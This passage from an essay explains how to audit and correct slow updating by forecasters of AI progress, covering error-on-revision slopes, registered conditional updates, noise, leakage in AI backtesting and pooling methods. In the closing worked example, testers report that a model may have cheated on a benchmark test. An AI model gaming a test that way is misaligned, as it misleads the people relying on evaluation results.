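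The auditor should also calculate standard errors that allow for shared news. Augenblick and Rabin had 593,218 forecasts of only 291 geopolitical events, and they clustered their standard errors by forecaster and by event. Dovern and colleagues allowed errors to be correlated across countries and over time.

### Registering updates in advance

Few AI panels will have a dozen comparable waves soon, but an auditor can learn a lot from one benchmark result if forecasters say beforehand how they will respond to it. Each forecaster writes down the chance of a strong result, the forecast they would make after one, and the forecast they would make otherwise. The organisers define "strong" exactly, including the test version and the deadline.

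An auditor can check the answers for consistency immediately, because the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the current one. Suppose a forecaster at 10% sees a 25% chance of a strong result. Moving to 28% after that result and to 4% otherwise is consistent. If the forecaster would instead move to 40% or 8%, the average is 16%, and they should revise today's forecast or change one of the other numbers.

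When the result arrives, the organisers ask again. If it is strong and the consistent forecaster moves from 10% to 19%, they have made half of the revision they registered:

(19 − 10) / (28 − 10) = 0.5

This is evidence that the forecaster underreacted by their own standard, and it doesn't require a long series of forecasts. The forecaster may still have a good reason, such as other news that arrived in the meantime, so the organisers should ask for one in the second survey. Where possible, they should run that survey within days of the result, before much else has happened.

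The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey came close to this design. It lacked only a second forecast from the same experts after AI had matched the team of virologists.

A good set of registered results includes some fairly likely ones and some less likely ones, so that at least a few will occur. It should also include disappointing results. A forecaster who makes the full revision after good news but only half of it after bad news is biased in one direction, which is a different fault from being slow.

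### Asking the same question twice

Noise in people's answers can hide slow updating. To measure this noise, organisers can repeat a question after a week or two without relevant news, preferably among many other questions so that people don't answer from memory.

Suppose the revisions of individual panellists have a variance of 40, and the covariance between successive revisions is 2. The slope is 2/40 = 0.05, which looks efficient. On the repeated question, the differences between people's two answers have a variance of 16. Each difference contains the noise from two answers, so each answer has a noise variance of 8. Noise has therefore lowered the covariance by 8 and raised the variance of the revisions by 16. Without it, the slope would be

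(2 + 8) / (40 − 16) = 0.42

The panel that looked efficient was quite slow to update. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the noise, so the organisers should repeat several questions.

Noise also inflates movement, by twice its variance for each revision. Noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points therefore adds 0.005 per revision. The geopolitical forecasters' average excess movement was 0.0137. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise could explain this only if its standard deviation were about 13 points for forecasts near 50%. They considered that implausible, but asking forecasters the same question again would have settled whether it was.

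Researchers now apply similar tests to AI systems. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's current belief predicts its next revision, using questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. A positive slope between the two means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) combines this slope with Augenblick and Rabin's test and corrects both tests for noise in the measured beliefs. The slope requires only two forecasts per question, so it would suit human panels that have met twice, provided they answered many unrelated questions.

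### AI forecasters as a comparison

An auditor can use an AI forecaster to estimate how far the news should have moved a panel. The auditor gives the AI the evidence available on the first date and asks for a forecast, then does the same in a fresh session with the evidence available on the second date. If the AI moves from 30% to 45% and the panel moves from 30% to 34%, the panel's revision is worth a closer look.

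AI systems are now good enough at ordinary questions to make this worthwhile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own benchmark, and Wilson found the best bots statistically tied with professional forecasters on Metaculus. But accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI progress. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If an AI makes the same mistake as the panel, comparing their forecasts won't reveal it.

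Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. AI forecasters are therefore a doubtful check on registered updates, at least until newer tests are available.

Reconstructing what an AI would have forecast in the past is harder than it sounds, because the answer can leak in through search or through training:

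- **Search.** *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions and found pervasive leaks. One cause is that a site can update an old page after the event.
- **Training.** A model trained after the event may already know what happened. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to disregard what it knows does not reproduce real ignorance.

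*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by replaying Polymarket questions with a frozen archive of Reddit posts. A model can read only posts written before a chosen date, and its training data must not include the outcome. The archive helped most models when people had discussed the event beforehand, but made forecasts worse when it held only speculation. So an auditor also has to check that the archive contains the kind of evidence the panel had.

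*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tries to estimate how much leakage has improved a model's score, using the gap between the model's training cutoff and the date each question resolved. That estimate could correct an average score, but an audit requires each forecast to be free of leakage.

Even a model that doesn't know the outcome may have seen the human forecasts, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns are likely to be in its training data or search results. If the model copies those forecasts, its agreement with them is not independent evidence that they are right.

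Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave small open models 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items and compared the models' revisions with the Metaculus crowd's. By that standard, the models updated much too little. Comparing revisions is sensible, because a news item may not justify a forecast of 100% even if the event later happens. But the method assumes that the crowd updates correctly, so it can't be used to audit the crowd. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026.

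The safest approach is to run several AI forecasters on the day of each wave and store their answers, so that the forecasts can't draw on later information. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something close to this for political questions, publishing expert, crowd and AI forecasts side by side, with the AI systems' reasoning and a note on how the dates differ. Before relying on an AI's revisions, the auditor should run the error-on-revision test on them too, because the AI may itself underreact or overreact to new evidence.

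### What each verdict establishes

| Finding | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Positive slope for the average, none for individuals | The average lagged behind what its members knew between them | Whether small delays by individuals also contributed |
| Positive slope for individuals | Their errors or later revisions were predictable | Whether they ignored news, delayed publishing or were still learning a new trend |
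| Slope near zero, narrow interval | Past revisions left little to correct | Whether they ignored some evidence altogether |
| Slope near zero, wide interval | Very little | Whether they are slow, efficient or excitable |
| Smaller revision than registered | The result counted for less than the forecaster had said it would | Whether the registered revision was right |
| Smaller revision than the AI's | The panel and the AI read the evidence differently | Which of them read it correctly |

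No row depends on whether the forecasts were too low. Each verdict applies only to the period audited. Forecasters who correctly allow for a slowdown seem to update too slowly until one comes, so an auditor whose data cover only a boom should say so and repeat the audit when conditions change.

Findings about individual forecasters may hold for longer. Augenblick and Rabin found a correlation of 0.23 between forecasters' excess movement in the first and second halves of the year, and 0.71 among those who forecast more often than average. Someone who has revised too much on many past questions will probably do so again, so a personal record is worth keeping.

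## How to correct slow updating without overshooting

If an audit shows that forecasts underreact, the obvious remedy is to push each new forecast further in the direction it has just moved. With an error-on-revision slope of β,

corrected forecast = current forecast + β × last revision

Suppose a panel's average date for a milestone moves from 2040 to 2036, a revision of −4 years. If the slope β is 1, the average has moved only half as far as it should, so the corrected date is 2036 − 4 = 2032.

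The revision has to be calculated from the panel's own forecasts. If the panel moves to 2034 in the next round, the revision is −2 years and the corrected date is still 2032. Someone who compared 2034 with the corrected date of 2032 would mistake the change for a two-year delay, add two more years and arrive at 2036.

Corrections to probabilities need to use the odds scale, because a forecast that has risen from 60% to 85% can't rise by another 25 points. That rise multiplied the odds by about 3.8, and multiplying them by 3.8 again gives a probability of 96%.

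### When the correction makes forecasts worse

Economists usually estimate β with hindsight. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether forecasters could have used it to correct their forecasts at the time. In each quarter, they estimated β from earlier data only, used it to correct the average US forecast for three quarters ahead, and compared the corrected forecast's errors with those of the uncorrected forecast.

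| Forecast | Change in mean squared error after correction |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | +25% |
| Real GDP | +12% |
| GDP price inflation | +2% |
| Consumer price inflation | −1.5% |
| Housing starts | −5% |
| Federal funds rate | −20% |

The correction made forecasts worse for nine of the 12 economic variables. In 2020, for example, forecasters cut their growth forecasts when the pandemic struck, and the correction cut them further just before the economy rebounded.

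Correcting forecasts worked much better for interest rates, which fell for decades while forecasters kept expecting too small a fall. Eva and Winkler suspect that this one-sided error explains the success. For ten-year Treasury yields, β didn't help, but adding the average past error to each forecast reduced the mean squared error by almost 30%. AI forecasts may be similar, since AI has beaten the median forecast so often, so adding the average past error might help more than β does. But this would correct a low starting point rather than slow updating, and it would overshoot once progress slowed.

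Correcting with a poor estimate of β can do more harm than slow updating. Slow updating leaves an error of β × revision, and correcting with an estimate *b* changes that error to (β − *b*) × revision. If the estimate is unbiased, the correction helps on average only when its standard error is smaller than β. With a true slope of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.5, the correction removes 0.09 units of squared error and adds 0.25. Even the well-studied slope for US inflation has a 95% interval of 0.25 to 2.2, which would put the corrected date anywhere from 2027 to 2035. A partial correction is safer. If β is equally likely to be 0 or 1, using 0.5 gives 2034, which is two years off in either case, while using 0 or 1 could leave the date four years off.

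Correcting an individual's forecast with a slope fitted to the group average can also make it worse. In the invented panel of Ana, Ben and Cal, the average had a slope of 0.75 although no member was clearly slow. On the first test, the fitted line raises the average forecast from 48 to 53, close to the outcome of 54. Ana had already moved from 40 to 52, and the same line would raise her forecast to 60, making it 6 points too high instead of 2 points too low.

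Another problem with borrowing a slope from inflation forecasts is that the slope depends on how often people answer. The inflation slope of 1.23 applies to quarterly revisions. A panel that updated just as slowly but answered every nine months would have a slope of about 0.4. LEAP's experts raised their mean rating of AI's importance by 0.20 levels over nine months. Correcting for slow updating would add another 0.25 levels with the quarterly slope but only 0.08 with the nine-month slope, though neither slope measures how fast AI experts update.

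Finally, a single β applies the same correction to all evidence, although people tend to underreact only to strong evidence. In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, enlarging every revision by half on a log-odds scale would roughly fix the response to evidence that should move someone from 50% to 95%. But it would take people to 53% when the evidence justified only 51%, making their overreaction worse. The researchers estimate that people switch from overreacting to underreacting when the evidence should move them from 50% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

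### What accurate forecasters do

The best evidence on good updating comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 participants and 481 questions. They recorded how often people changed their forecasts, how far they moved them, and how often they re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, to keep luck on particular questions from creating a link between the two.

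The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts for an untrained forecaster. In this version of the score, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster with average habits gets 0.36.

| Habit | Low level | Brier score | High level | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
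| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The small changes were mostly a sign of a good starting forecast, because people who made them were more accurate on their first answer and had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than others but became more accurate over time.

Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply telling people to make small updates. When they recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller changes, scores got worse by up to 4%. Participants were slightly too slow on average, but correcting this uniformly, by making everyone's changes 20% to 30% larger, improved scores by only 0.3%.

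Training helped more. The organisers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of instruction in using base rates, combining sources and updating on news. The training improved accuracy by 8% to 10%, and the trained forecasters made 12% smaller updates without being told to.

The finding about small steps probably does not carry over to AI. Atanasov and colleagues note that it may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, which release a few very informative results. Some AI news arrives gradually, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic arrived all at once. Massey and Wu found that people underreact most when change is frequent and the evidence is clear, and a habit of small steps would make that worse. AI forecasters should copy the frequent checking but base the size of each change on the evidence.

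### Practical remedies and their costs

**Scheduled revisions** help forecasters who rarely look at the evidence, or who change their minds without publishing. Their main drawback is the time they take, and each additional revision tends to help less. Superforecasters in the tournament averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, and within that group, those who forecast more often were no longer reliably more accurate. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI forecaster that revises its answer as it researches. Its average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 on 229 questions, but changed little in the last quarter of the research.

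**Stating updates in advance** makes it harder to explain away a surprise, but it is hard to find events that would change someone's mind. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

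The process took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Eight forecasters is a very small sample, and nobody yet knows whether they will update as they said. A single forecaster, though, can write down two conditional forecasts in a few minutes.

**Explicit models** show which assumption a new result should change. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that a critic can keep the structure of someone's model and insert different probabilities. But a mistake in the structure affects every forecast, as the AI Futures Project found in November. Forecasters also have to decide when to override the model. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Robert Fildes and others in which experts' small adjustments made statistical forecasts worse and their large ones made them better. That suggests overriding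 the model only for a substantial reason.

Making a new forecast before looking at the old one should reduce the old one's influence. The case for this is indirect. Economists' forecasts stay too close to their previous ones, but the tournament forecasters were mostly right to trust their earlier answers. Someone who ignores the old forecast may forget good reasons for it and add noise, so it is better to write down the new number first, then compare it with the old one and explain the difference.

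**Pooling that corrects for shared information** addresses an average that is slow because its members hold different evidence. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed asking people for their own forecast and for their guess of everyone else's average. Let *f* be the average forecast and *g* the average guess. People know the shared information but not each other's private evidence, so *g* stays closer to what everyone already knew. The gap *f* − *g* therefore shows which way the private evidence points. The cautious version of their method adds this gap to *f* once. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds it twice:

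corrected average = *f* + 2(*f* − *g*)

The formula gives the exact answer in the earlier inflation example, where inflation will be 4% but the average forecast is 3%. Members who know the answer is 4% correctly guess that the average forecast will be 3%. The others think an average of 3% or 1% is equally likely, so they guess 2%. The average guess is 2.5%, which is 0.5 points below the average forecast, so the corrected average is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4%. If everyone had the same evidence, *f* and *g* would be equal and the formula would leave the average forecast unchanged.

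Rilling's version beat the simple average in all 12 experiments it was tested on, which included guessing calories, grocery prices and the bias of coins. The gains were smallest, at about 1% and 3%, for the two sets of basketball predictions, the only real forecasts of future events. Rilling proves that in large crowds the method does at least as well as the simple average in expectation, assuming that informed members each hold separate evidence. Several employees of one AI company who have all seen the same unpublished result would violate that assumption. The method also doesn't correct for members who update too slowly themselves. It adds only one question, so it is worth trying on AI panels alongside the simple average.

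### The case for leaving a forecast alone

A forecaster who is determined not to be slow may overreact to noise. In Massey and Wu's two business examples, a rule that always favours faster revision would have helped the bicycle maker Schwinn, which dismissed mountain bikes as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its dominance of the American market as a result. But the same rule would have hurt Xerox, which saw Japanese chipmakers move towards X-ray manufacturing in the late 1980s and shifted substantial resources to follow a change that never happened.

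Following other forecasters is another risk, although economists could do more of it. Eva and Winkler found that errors fell by 1% to 21% for all 23 variables they tested when they moved individual forecasts towards the consensus, based on how far each person had been from it in the previous quarter. But this can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares, and AI panels' mistakes have often been shared. It can also lead forecasters to count the same news twice. Suppose a benchmark result justifies a rise from 20% to 30%. A forecaster who makes that revision, sees a colleague do the same and treats the colleague's move as separate, equally strong evidence will end up at about 42%.

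Reversals can also reduce trust in forecasters, but errors seem to reduce it more. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) had 368 students use snow forecasts from two successive days to decide whether schools should close. On a six-point scale, average trust was 3.21 when the forecast stayed the same and 3.07 when it changed. It was 3.35 when the final forecast was right and 2.93 when it was wrong. They conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

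AI forecasters face a less favourable trade-off. The students learned the outcome immediately, but readers of a forecast for 2035 will see every reversal years before they can tell whether it improved accuracy. Forecasters therefore have a reason to explain revisions well and to say beforehand what would reverse them.

### A worked revision

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI reaches some milestone by the end of 2030. The forecaster puts the chance of fast progress at 40%, and thinks the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in time if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. A new model's test score is due in June, and the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of passing a stated threshold if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow.

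These numbers determine both possible revisions in advance. A pass is five times as likely under fast progress, so it would raise the chance of fast progress to 77% and the forecast to 48%. A failure would lower the forecast to 24%.

In June the model passes, but the testers report that it may have cheated. Before looking at the registered numbers, the forecaster writes down a fresh estimate of 36%. That revision is only a third as large as the registered one, so it needs a reason, which here is the possible cheating. That possibility can go directly into the calculation. If there was a 10% chance that cheating would produce a pass whatever the model's real ability, the chance of a pass becomes 55% under fast progress and 19% under slow progress. The likelihood ratio then falls from 5 to 2.9, and the forecast should be 43%.

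The forecaster publishes 43% and makes no further correction. Even if an audit had found a slope of 0.5, adding half of the 13-point revision would give about 50%, which is higher than the forecaster's estimate would be if the score were known to be genuine. Other forecasters' reactions to the same score don't justify raising the forecast further either.

The testers plan to repeat the test with cheating blocked. The forecaster gives the model a 78% chance of passing again, which would raise the forecast to 48%, and a 22% chance of failing, which would lower it to 24%. The published forecast of 43% is the weighted average of the two, so it already accounts for both results. The forecaster publishes both conditional forecasts alongside it and schedules the next revision for the day the new score comes out.
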